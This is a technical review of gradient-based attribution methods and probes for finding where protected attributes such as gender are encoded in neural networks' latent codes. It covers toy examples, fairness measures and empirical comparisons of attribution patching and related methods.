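# Gradient-based saliency for locating protected attributes in a neural network's internal representation

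## Protected attributes, latent codes and gradient scores

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, that should not affect decisions about a person. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, tie the term to legal protection against discrimination. Many machine-learning papers use the term "sensitive attribute" for the same thing.

A neural network can pick up a protected attribute that was withheld from it, because other features predict that attribute. These features are called proxy attributes. *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives hair length and beards as examples for gender in photographs. In text, the name of a country or a language can be a proxy for race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compared explicit mentions of race with indirect cues inside language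 models and found that they point to partly overlapping sets of neurons. Explicit mentions led to words like "Asian" and "Black", while indirect cues led to Haiti, Nigeria and Vietnam.

A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers before producing an output. This list is called a latent code, written here as z = (z₁, …, z_d), and each number is one dimension. In a language model's layer, researchers usually call a dimension a neuron. Training, rather than a person, determines what each dimension represents, and a code used to detect pneumonia may also contain information about the patient's sex.

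Researchers use gradient-based saliency methods to find the latent dimensions that matter for the protected attribute. These methods take the derivative of some output with respect to each dimension and convert it into an importance score. Researchers then mask, perturb or zero the highest-scoring dimensions, hoping to remove the attribute's influence and little else.

### Reading an attribute, using it and locating it

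The standard evidence that a code contains an attribute comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the code. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formally defines an original model, which maps an input to a task label, and a probe, which maps one layer's code to the property of interest. The original model's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. If the probe then predicts the attribute well on new inputs, the code carries information about it.

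Such probes succeed very often. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes networks trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. Their frozen features predicted age, race and sex across all the tasks and image types. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a logistic-regression probe with three board-certified radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, and the probe recovered more demographic information from the model's features than the radiologists could from the images. In text, *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) recovered patients' gender in health records from a summarisation model's averaged vectors with scores of 0.995 to 0.997, where guessing gives 0.50, even after a mitigation had made gender harder to recover from the last token's vector.

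A high score still needs a yardstick. One check trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones; the difference, called selectivity, exposes a probe that merely memorises. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a floor, meaning what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, meaning what the full input could predict. The normalised score is

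U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A text-only baseline is important when judging probes for protected attributes. Garg re-examined published reading probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes' accuracies are 0.94 to 0.98, while a classifier using only short word sequences from the conversation reaches 0.92 to 0.98. Every reading probe falls within the classifier's 95% interval. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so the accuracies don't show whether the model represents the user's attributes at all.

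Low scores are also ambiguous, because the model may not encode the attribute or the audit may be too weak to detect it. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a linear probe's performance depends jointly on the geometry of the code, the share of inputs that carry any demographic evidence and the sample size.

Even if the probe passes every check, it does not show that the task model uses the attribute, because the probe's accuracy does not depend on what later layers do with the code. Belinkov describes experiments in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the model's codes. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, also distinguish an X-ray model encoding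 race or sex from using it, and say it is unclear how to establish use.

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to intervene on its code. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property and measures how much worse the model does at its main task. High probe accuracy was a poor predictor of the size of the drop. The removal has to be precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than the older removal procedure did, so a drop in performance was no evidence that the model used the property. Two newer procedures passed the same check. However, Belinkov also reports a study in which the probe had found something the model used. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a language model's codes along a probe's gradient, which improved its performance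 on sentences that test subject–verb agreement.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two registers. One used wording more common among women (hedges, tag questions, "we") and the other used wording more common among men. They also added an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered the register with an accuracy of 0.988 and the gender of the name with 0.717. The register changed the complexity and formality of the responses, while the name had no significant effect on any measure. The name's gender therefore seems to be present in the latent code without affecting the output, whereas register, a proxy for gender, does affect it. However, the paper's behavioural results come from GPT-4 unless it states otherwise, so the responses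 and the probes may belong to different models.

That leaves the matter of which dimensions carry the attribute. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed ranking neurons with the help of a probe and named as one application finding "neurons responsible for sensitive attributes like gender, race or politeness". Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested such rankings on the 768 neurons of layers in multilingual BERT, a language model, for grammatical attributes such as number and tense. They compared three rankings:

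- by the size of a linear probe's weights;
- by greedy selection with a probe that assumes Gaussian-distributed values;
- by the difference between the average codes of the classes, with no probe at all.

In roughly half of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe using a random or even reversed ranking was more accurate than the other probe using its supposedly best ranking. Accuracy on the top neurons therefore reflects the quality of both the probe and the ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov altered the selected neurons inside the model, the probe-free ranking, which was unremarkable on the accuracy test, best identified the neurons the model used. These findings are directly relevant to gradient scores because a linear probe computes w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b, whose derivative with respect to zᵢ is wᵢ, so ranking by weight is already ranking by gradient.

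### The gradient scores

Let F(z) be any single number that a network or a probe computes from the code. The plain gradient score of dimension i is

∂F(z) / ∂zᵢ,

the rate at which F changes when zᵢ moves by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, delivers this derivative for all dimensions in one backward pass. Saliency maps take its absolute value, which discards the direction of the effect.

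Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the dimension's value:

zᵢ · ∂F(z) / ∂zᵢ.

"Input" here means the code, since the code is what the rest of the network receives. Zhang and colleagues treat multiplying by the input as a visualisation choice and keep only the gradient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the multiplication changes what the score measures, and their example is convincing. Two investments yield a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final capital, so the first contributes more. The plain gradient therefore suits small changes to a code, but deleting part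 of the code requires the product of gradient and input.

The reason is that gradient × input estimates the effect of deletion. Write z⁽ⁱ⁼⁰⁾ for the code with dimension i set to zero and everything else unchanged. As Ancona and colleagues note, the following holds exactly:

F(z) − F(z⁽ⁱ⁼⁰⁾) = zᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂zᵢ while dimension i runs from 0 to zᵢ).

Computing the average takes extra passes through the network. Putting the derivative at the actual value in its place gives zᵢ · ∂F(z)/∂zᵢ, and reversing the sign gives the change that zeroing causes:

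F(z⁽ⁱ⁼⁰⁾) − F(z) ≈ −zᵢ · ∂F(z)/∂zᵢ.

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around z. The next term is ½zᵢ² · ∂²F(z)/∂zᵢ², which vanishes when F is linear in zᵢ and grows with the square of the dimension's value. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves that terms mixing dimension i with other dimensions drop out because only dimension i changes. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) writes out the second-order version, expanding from the zeroed point instead of z. If F is a loss, a positive gradient × input predicts that zeroing the dimension will lower the loss.

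Ablating a dimension to zero is only a convention. Many studies instead set it to its average μᵢ over the data, and the matching estimate is (μᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂F(z)/∂zᵢ. The two estimates can differ greatly. For example, a dimension that equals 5 for every person contains no information about gender, yet its gradient × input may be high, while the estimate based on the average is zero.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, handle a problem that both scores share: where F has flattened out, the derivative can be zero even though the dimension mattered on the way there. The method averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline z′ to z:

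IGᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(z′ + α(z − z′)) / ∂zᵢ dα.

In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The scores add up to F(z) − F(z′), a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the results that single out the straight line among possible paths, and notes that each result considers only a class of methods chosen in advance.

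The user still has to choose the baseline. It is often a black picture for images and the zero vector for latent codes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, use the average features of members of a demographic group who share the person's true label, so the scores describe how the person differs from a typical member of that group. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, apply the idea inside a language model by scaling a neuron's weight up from zero, whereas most other methods scale its activation.

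Integrated gradients move all dimensions from the baseline together, so a dimension's score does not estimate the effect of zeroing that dimension alone. For example, suppose F = z₁z₂, both values are 1, and the baseline is zero. Zeroing either dimension lowers F by 1, and gradient × input also gives each dimension a score of 1. Integrated gradients split the total change in F equally, giving each dimension ½. For a linear F, all three methods agree.

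Attribution patching starts from a comparison between two inputs. Activation patching, the exact experiment, runs the model on one input, replaces an internal value a with the value a* that it takes on the other input, and records the change in F. Attribution patching estimates that change as

(a* − a) · ∂F/∂a,

with the derivative taken on the original run. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, point out that two forward passes and one backward pass cover every internal value at once, whereas the exact experiment needs a separate run for each. Setting a* to zero turns the formula into −a · ∂F/∂a, which is gradient × input with the sign reversed. The price of the shortcut is the gap between exact and estimated effect, which *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) calls the residual. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*,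 found that it can hide components that matter, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) accordingly treats the method as a screen, with a second-order correction for the components it flags as unreliable.

None of these formulas fixes what F is, and studies of protected attributes differentiate three quite different outputs.

- **A probe's prediction of the attribute.** Zhang and colleagues do this, and the scoring then needs no attribute labels, since the probe supplies the prediction. A high score shows how that particular probe reads the code. If several dimensions hold the same information, another probe of equal accuracy may rely on different ones.
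- **A task model's loss.** The scores now concern dimensions that affect the task, for any reason. Gender enters only through some further comparison, for instance between groups or with a probe's scores.
- **The gap between two demographic words**, such as log P("woman") − log P("man") for the next word. Marks and colleagues use a gap of this form for grammar, with "are" and "is". It is the model's own output, so it comes closest to showing use, though only for those words in those prompts.

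Each score is for a single input. To rank dimensions over a whole dataset, Marks and colleagues sum the scores over the positions in each text and then average over examples. Positive and negative scores can cancel in an average unless a study takes absolute values first, so two studies with the same formula may rank dimensions differently.

### Variational and sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder turns an input x into a probability distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each dimension, and the decoder rebuilds x from a sample. Training maximises E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)). The expectation rewards faithful reconstruction, and the KL term, a measure of how far two distributions differ, keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a simple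 prior p. Some variants, such as FactorVAE, also push the dimensions to be independent, in the hope that each will encode one factor of variation and that only a few will encode gender. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this works on real data. A face varies in more ways than the code has dimensions, so several factors share a dimension, and deleting a "gender dimension" removes useful information while leaving traces of gender in other dimensions.

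A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes the other way and spreads an existing code over many more entries than it has dimensions. Marks and colleagues write an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x),

where the vᵢ are learned directions of length one, the fᵢ(x) say how strongly each is present, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each pair of direction and activation is an SAE latent. Their dictionaries hold 64 times as many latents as the vector has dimensions, and a penalty during training keeps most fᵢ(x) at zero. The attraction is legibility: crowdworkers rated the latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons. The reconstruction is incomplete, with the error accounting for 1 to 15% of the variance. Gradient scores carry over directly. With the error held fixed, the derivative of F with respect to fᵢ is the gradient of F with respect to x,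 projected onto vᵢ, and the estimated effect of deleting the latent is minus fᵢ(x) times that number.

### Fairness measures and two datasets

Whether an edit to the code has helped is usually a question about the task model's predictions. Let y be the true label, ŷ the prediction and s the protected attribute with values s₁ and s₂. The demographic parity gap compares how often each group receives the positive prediction:

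Δ_DP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = s₁) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = s₂)|.

The equal opportunity gap makes the comparison only among people whose true label is positive:

Δ_EO = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = s₁, y = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = s₂, y = 1)|.

The measures can disagree when the true label is more common in one group. A perfect classifier then has an equal opportunity gap of zero but a demographic parity gap above zero. For the label "Oval Face" and gender in the face dataset below, Zhang and colleagues put this demographic parity gap at 0.094. The abbreviation EO is also ambiguous, since Popoola and Sheppard use it not for equal opportunity but for equalized odds, a stricter criterion that adds the gap in false positive rates.

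Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and protected attribute. Suppose a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses labels every man a professor and every woman a nurse. On a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Two datasets appear often in this research. CelebA contains 202,599 images of celebrities' faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "Male", "Young" and "Attractive". Researchers can conveniently treat one attribute as protected and use another as the task label, though labels like "Attractive" record annotators' opinions and "Male" reduces gender to a binary. Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019, consists of nearly 400,000 short English biographies from the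 web, each labeled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender based on the pronouns in the text. Marks and colleagues use only the professors and nurses and train on data in which gender predicts profession perfectly, so a classifier can fit the labels by learning either one.

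## When gradient scores find the attribute and when they miss it

It is hard to tell whether a ranking of a large network's dimensions is correct, because nobody fully knows how the network encodes gender. A small invented representation is easier to check because we know where gender is stored. Let s be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let a probe predict "woman" whenever its output F is positive. If z₁ = s and z₂ holds something unrelated, such as the lighting of a photograph, a good probe is F = 2z₁. Its gradient is (2, 0), which correctly ranks z₁ first, since zeroing z₁ removes gender and leaves the lighting intact. Small changes to this representation can make the gradient largest for a dimension that is the wrong one to zero.

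### Five small codes

Suppose both dimensions hold gender, so that z₁ = z₂ = s. The probes 2z₁ and z₁ + z₂ then give the same output for every person, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher whose probe is 2z₁ will zero z₁ and see the probe's accuracy fall to 50%, but a new probe can still predict gender perfectly from z₂.

Which probe the researcher gets depends on the random starting weights, not on where gender is. The two dimensions have identical values, so gradient descent updates both weights equally and never changes the difference between them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are collinear, no ranking can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Two interchangeable features can swap places in up to half of all retrainings, and rankings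 were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Most of that evidence comes from tabular data and from SHAP, a score that averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features. But the proof requires only equally good models that rank the features in opposite orders, as 2z₁ and 2z₂ do. Averaging the scores over at least 25 models brought the rate of swaps below 1% but produced ties, which are correct for a code that stores gender twice.

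A dimension can also score high even if it carries no information about gender by itself. Let z₁ = s + n and z₂ = n, where s is gender coded as ±1 and n is noise unrelated to gender. The best probe is z₁ − z₂, which cancels the noise and recovers s exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the two dimensions get the same score in absolute value. But if n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a probe using only z₁ is right 84% of the time, while one using only z₂ is right 50% of the time. Zeroing z₁ thus removes all information about gender, while zeroing z₂ only makes gender harder to read.

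This example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where the noise is a heartbeat that two sensors pick up along with brain activity. The paper also gives a more extreme case, in which one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other only 0.04. The best linear classifier puts twice as much weight on the second channel, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, and this raises the correlation with the class to 0.92.

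Their remedy is to multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which gives, up to a constant, the covariance between each dimension and the probe's output. In the small code, z₁ has a covariance of 1 with the output and z₂ has a covariance of 0, as it should. More elaborate scores don't necessarily help, since several of them reduce to the weight vector when the model is linear, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out. Ablation doesn't necessarily help either. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows analytically, for a two-dimensional problem of this type, that removing the suppressor or shuffling its values increases the classifier's error whenever the noise in the two dimensions is correlated. The suppressor therefore counts as important under both tests, although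 its score under the covariance method is exactly zero.

The high score for z₂ correctly shows that the probe uses z₂, but it is wrong as a guide to where gender is stored. Testing each dimension alone would avoid this error but miss information that is only present in a combination of dimensions. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that such one-at-a-time measures are insufficient. For example, let z₁ be the result of a coin flip, 1 or −1, and let z₂ = s·z₁. Neither dimension predicts gender by itself, but their product is s.

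Saturation produces the opposite error, a low score for a dimension that matters. Suppose the probe is F = sigmoid(10z₁), where the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. At z₁ = 1 the output is 0.99995 and the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient and gradient × input are both about 0.00045. But zeroing z₁ would lower the output to 0.5. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give about 0.5, which matches the effect of zeroing z₁ because the method attributes the whole change in F to the only dimension.

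Saturation also distorts averages over a dataset. The same probe's gradient at z₁ = 0 is 2.5, about 5,500 times as large as at z₁ = 1, so one face that the probe cannot classify outweighs thousands that it classifies with confidence. An easy fix for a probe is to differentiate the sigmoid's input, 10z₁, whose derivative is 10 for every face. This doesn't help when the flat region lies deeper inside the network.

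Gradient scores also depend on the scale of each dimension. Dividing z₁ by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weight on it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the gradient for z₁ ten times larger. Gradient × input stays the same because the value shrinks by the same factor. Adding a constant to a dimension and subtracting it in the next layer leaves the gradient unchanged but changes gradient × input. Standardising every dimension to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before scoring removes both problems.

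Scale also affects what a probe learns. Suppose z₁ = s and z₂ = s/10, and the training procedure penalises large squared weights, as is common. The smallest weights that produce the output 2s are about 1.98 for z₁ and 0.20 for z₂. So z₂ has a tenth of the gradient of z₁ and a hundredth of the gradient × input, although it determines a person's gender just as reliably.

Finally, an attribute need not line up with any dimension. Let t be 1 for people who smile and −1 for people who don't, independently of gender, and let

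z₁ = (s + t)/√2 and z₂ = (s − t)/√2.

Gender now lies along the diagonal. The probe (z₁ + z₂)/√2 recovers it perfectly, with a gradient of about 0.71 for each dimension. After z₁ is zeroed, z₂ still determines gender for half of the people, and a probe is at chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 75%. The same is true of smiling, so the deletion has removed half of each attribute. If gender were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, each would have a gradient of 0.036 and the ranking would be arbitrary.

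*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attributes line up better with dimensions in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately than elsewhere in the network. This would explain why the paper's circuits needed about a hundred times fewer of these neurons than layer output dimensions.

When there is no single dimension to score, one can score a direction instead. For a vector v of length one, the directional derivative is

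v · ∇F = v₁ ∂F/∂z₁ + … + v_d ∂F/∂z_d,

the rate at which F changes as the code moves along v. Kim and colleagues built a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) on it in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Collect inputs that show a concept, along with random inputs, and compute their latent codes.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weight vector, scaled to length one, is the concept vector v.
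3. For each input of some class, compute the derivative of the task model's score for that class along v.
4. Report the fraction of inputs for which the derivative is positive, and compare it with the fractions for vectors trained on random sets.

For an occupation classifier, this would give the share of nurses for whom a small step towards "woman" raises the score for "nurse". The derivative is that of the task model, so the result reflects how the model uses the direction. But the direction still comes from a probe. In the noise-cancelling code, the concept vector would be (1, −1)/√2, even though changing a person's gender moves the code only along z₁.

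### Tests on trained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

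Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps whether the weights were trained or random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A bird remained recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the researchers kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost immediately.

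Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the input, which dominates the product of gradient and input. The same can happen in a latent code, where a dimension with large values tends to have a large absolute gradient × input under any probe, even one trained on shuffled gender labels. Comparing the real probe's ranking with one from a shuffled-label probe is therefore a useful check. If the two look alike, the real probe's ranking mostly reflects how large each dimension's values are.

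Later work showed that the tests are a poor way to choose between methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise score extremely well, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also found that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. When they randomised a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-34, its outputs still correlated with the original ones, because the network has connections that carry information past each layer. When they blurred parts of the image in order of importance and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task. On images with several objects,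 only one of which determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both passed. The tests can thus rule out a score that ignores training, but a score that passes may still rank the dimensions badly.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a score reveals how the output would respond if a feature changed. Their theorem covers methods that share the completeness of integrated gradients and are also linear, meaning that a feature's score depends only on its own term when the model is a sum of separate terms. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP. For such methods, and for any class of models about as flexible as a neural network, the theorem states that

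specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which a test based on the score correctly recognises each of two behaviours, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. Random guessing achieves equality, so the guarantee for these methods is no better than for random guessing.

An integrated-gradients score can misrepresent how a model behaves near the input because it depends on how the function changes between the baseline and the input, which can be far apart. Take F(z) = 0.8z² − z, with an input of z = 1 and a baseline of 0. At the input, the slope is +0.6, so raising z slightly raises F. But the score is −0.2, the change in F from the baseline to the input, which wrongly suggests that raising z lowers F. Bilodeau and colleagues studied models of the form azⁿ − z, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, complete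 and linear methods gave the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

The plain gradient always gives the correct answer to this question if the change is small enough. It was wrong in the saturation example, where integrated gradients were right, because zeroing z₁ was a large change.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the failures the theorem allows occur in real networks. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks, picked 20 test examples and moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. They then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect and which features had a large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance on both. Plain gradients and two other local methods did better on simple tabular data, but on image pixels no method did much better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend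 running the model repeatedly with changed inputs instead. The theorem doesn't apply to a linear probe, because the probe's slope is the same everywhere, so it matters most when F is the output or loss of a deep task model.

### Probes and baselines

Even a linear probe with an exact gradient may rely on features unrelated to the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when those features don't make the probe more accurate.

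In a simple example, a linear probe classifies four people by gender using two features, one for gender and one for profession. The two women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the two men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The gender feature alone classifies everyone correctly, but standard training methods tend towards the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest person. The margin is 1 with the gender feature alone and 1.41 with equal weight on both features, the largest that any linear classifier can achieve here. The probe therefore gives gender and profession the same gradient, although each profession is equally common among women and men. Profession matches gender only for the two people closest to the gender-only dividing line.

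The covariance method gives the profession feature a score of 0 in this example. The score would be nonzero in a dataset where profession and gender are correlated, since profession would then be a proxy for gender.

Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP, which removes an attribute by repeatedly training such a linear probe and deleting the direction the probe relies on. They trained task classifiers only on examples with the same value of the attribute. These classifiers could not have learned to use the attribute, so a good removal method should not have changed their predictions. But whenever the attribute and the task label were correlated in the data used for the removal, accuracy fell below 60% on two datasets, one involving the author's gender in tweets and the other the author's race. On a third dataset, about whether one sentence contradicts another, it fell to chance. Stopping early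 did not solve the problem, because on synthetic text the classifier depended more on the unwanted attribute after some rounds of removal than it had at the start.

This is a further problem for amnesic probing, because the accuracy of these classifiers dropped even though none of them used the attribute. Methods that zero individual dimensions can have the same problem if they rank the dimensions with a probe. When gender and profession are correlated, the top-ranked dimensions may include some that encode profession, and deleting them will lower the accuracy of a profession classifier that never used gender.

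The baseline is another choice that can create or hide an effect. Take a dimension that averages 2 among men and 4 among women, and a linear output F = z, so that the integrated-gradients score is simply the person's value minus the baseline. A typical man and a typical woman then receive these scores:

| Baseline | Typical woman | Typical man |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 2 |
| Average of everyone (half women) | 1 | −1 |
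| Average of the other gender | 2 | −2 |
| Average of the person's own gender | 0 | 0 |

If the baseline is the person's own group, the dimension that distinguishes men from women scores zero for both, so this is the worst baseline for locating the group attribute. A zero baseline gives both people positive scores even though this dimension sets them apart, and zero may be far from every value in the data.

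Comparing scores between groups can mislead when each group has its own baseline. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) gives the example of two loan applicants with incomes of $60,000 and $62,000, from groups with average incomes of $50,000 and $55,000 respectively. The model weighs income identically for both applicants. If each applicant's baseline is their own group's average, the income scores are proportional to 10 and 7, so the model appears to give less weight to the second applicant's income. With a baseline of $50,000 for both, the scores are proportional to 10 and 12, which matches the actual difference in income. A network can also be trained so that its explanations hide its use of a protected attribute.

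### Errors of attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of an experiment that researchers can also run, so they can measure the estimate's errors directly. But they cannot run the experiment for every activation in a large model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations they might want to replace. Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the estimate misses important components.

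One reason gradient scores miss an attribute is saturation in a language model's attention mechanism, which distributes weights over the earlier tokens. If one token already has nearly all the weight, a tiny change to an activation has almost no effect, but replacing the whole activation may shift the attention elsewhere. An improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the derivative only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the affected components together takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

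The other is cancellation, which can occur when a component influences the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP* reduces this risk by repeating the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute results.

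*When Attribution Patching Lies* measured the size of these errors across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. The tasks included recalling facts, comparing numbers and working out which of two named people receives something ("names" in the table). The table lists some of these errors in percent, alongside those of integrated gradients and the paper's second-order correction, which accounts for curvature either once or in five smaller steps.

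| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 17.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | too costly | 8.4 | 3.5 |

The benefit of the better methods ranges from large to almost none, depending on the case. For facts in Pythia-410M, every method was off by more than 60%. A low average error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

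The paper also offers a warning sign that doesn't require the exact experiment. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, the reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇F · δ|),

the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. High values mean trouble. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

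In the sigmoid code, R is about 5 for zeroing z₁ in sigmoid(10z₁), so the score flags the gradient's estimate of 0.00045. The true effect is 0.5. The one-step correction raises the estimate only to 0.0027, while five steps raise it to 0.45.

RelP (relevance patching), described by Arora and colleagues, instead changes the backward pass. It treats parts of the network's nonlinear operations as constants at their current values, including the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the gating factor of each neuron. It also halves the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied. These changes produce a linear model that gives the same output as the network on the current input, and a single backward pass through it produces all the scores. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it misses any influence a component has on those weights.

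This trade-off seems to work well in practice. *RelP* (2025) compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompts of the names task in eight language models. RelP's estimates were more accurate, particularly for the outputs of the layers that contain the neurons. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP than with integrated gradients in nearly all settings, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. They also report that RelP was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025 to compare methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

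But the best method on a benchmark may not be the best for a particular edit. The method GIM, for example, was designed to trace connections between components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* used it to score individual heads and found it significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. A researcher who wants to zero single neurons needs a method that scores single neurons accurately. The comparisons above involve grammar, facts and names, so they don't show which method works best for gender or race.

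### Checking a ranking

Four inexpensive checks catch most of these failures, although each has a blind spot.

Testing whether the attribute is gone requires training a new probe on the edited codes, because the old probe still relies on the dimensions it learned to use before the edit. In the code that stores gender twice, the old probe falls to 50% after the deletion, while the new one reaches 100%. The new probe should be able to combine dimensions nonlinearly, or it will miss cases like z₂ = s·z₁. Its accuracy must also be compared with the right target, which may be above 50%. If 80% of the nurses in a balanced dataset are women and 80% of the professors are men, profession alone predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so a probe may stay at 80% after a perfect removal. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by training the comparison probe on examples that all have the same task label, such as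 only nurses, so that profession can't help predict gender.

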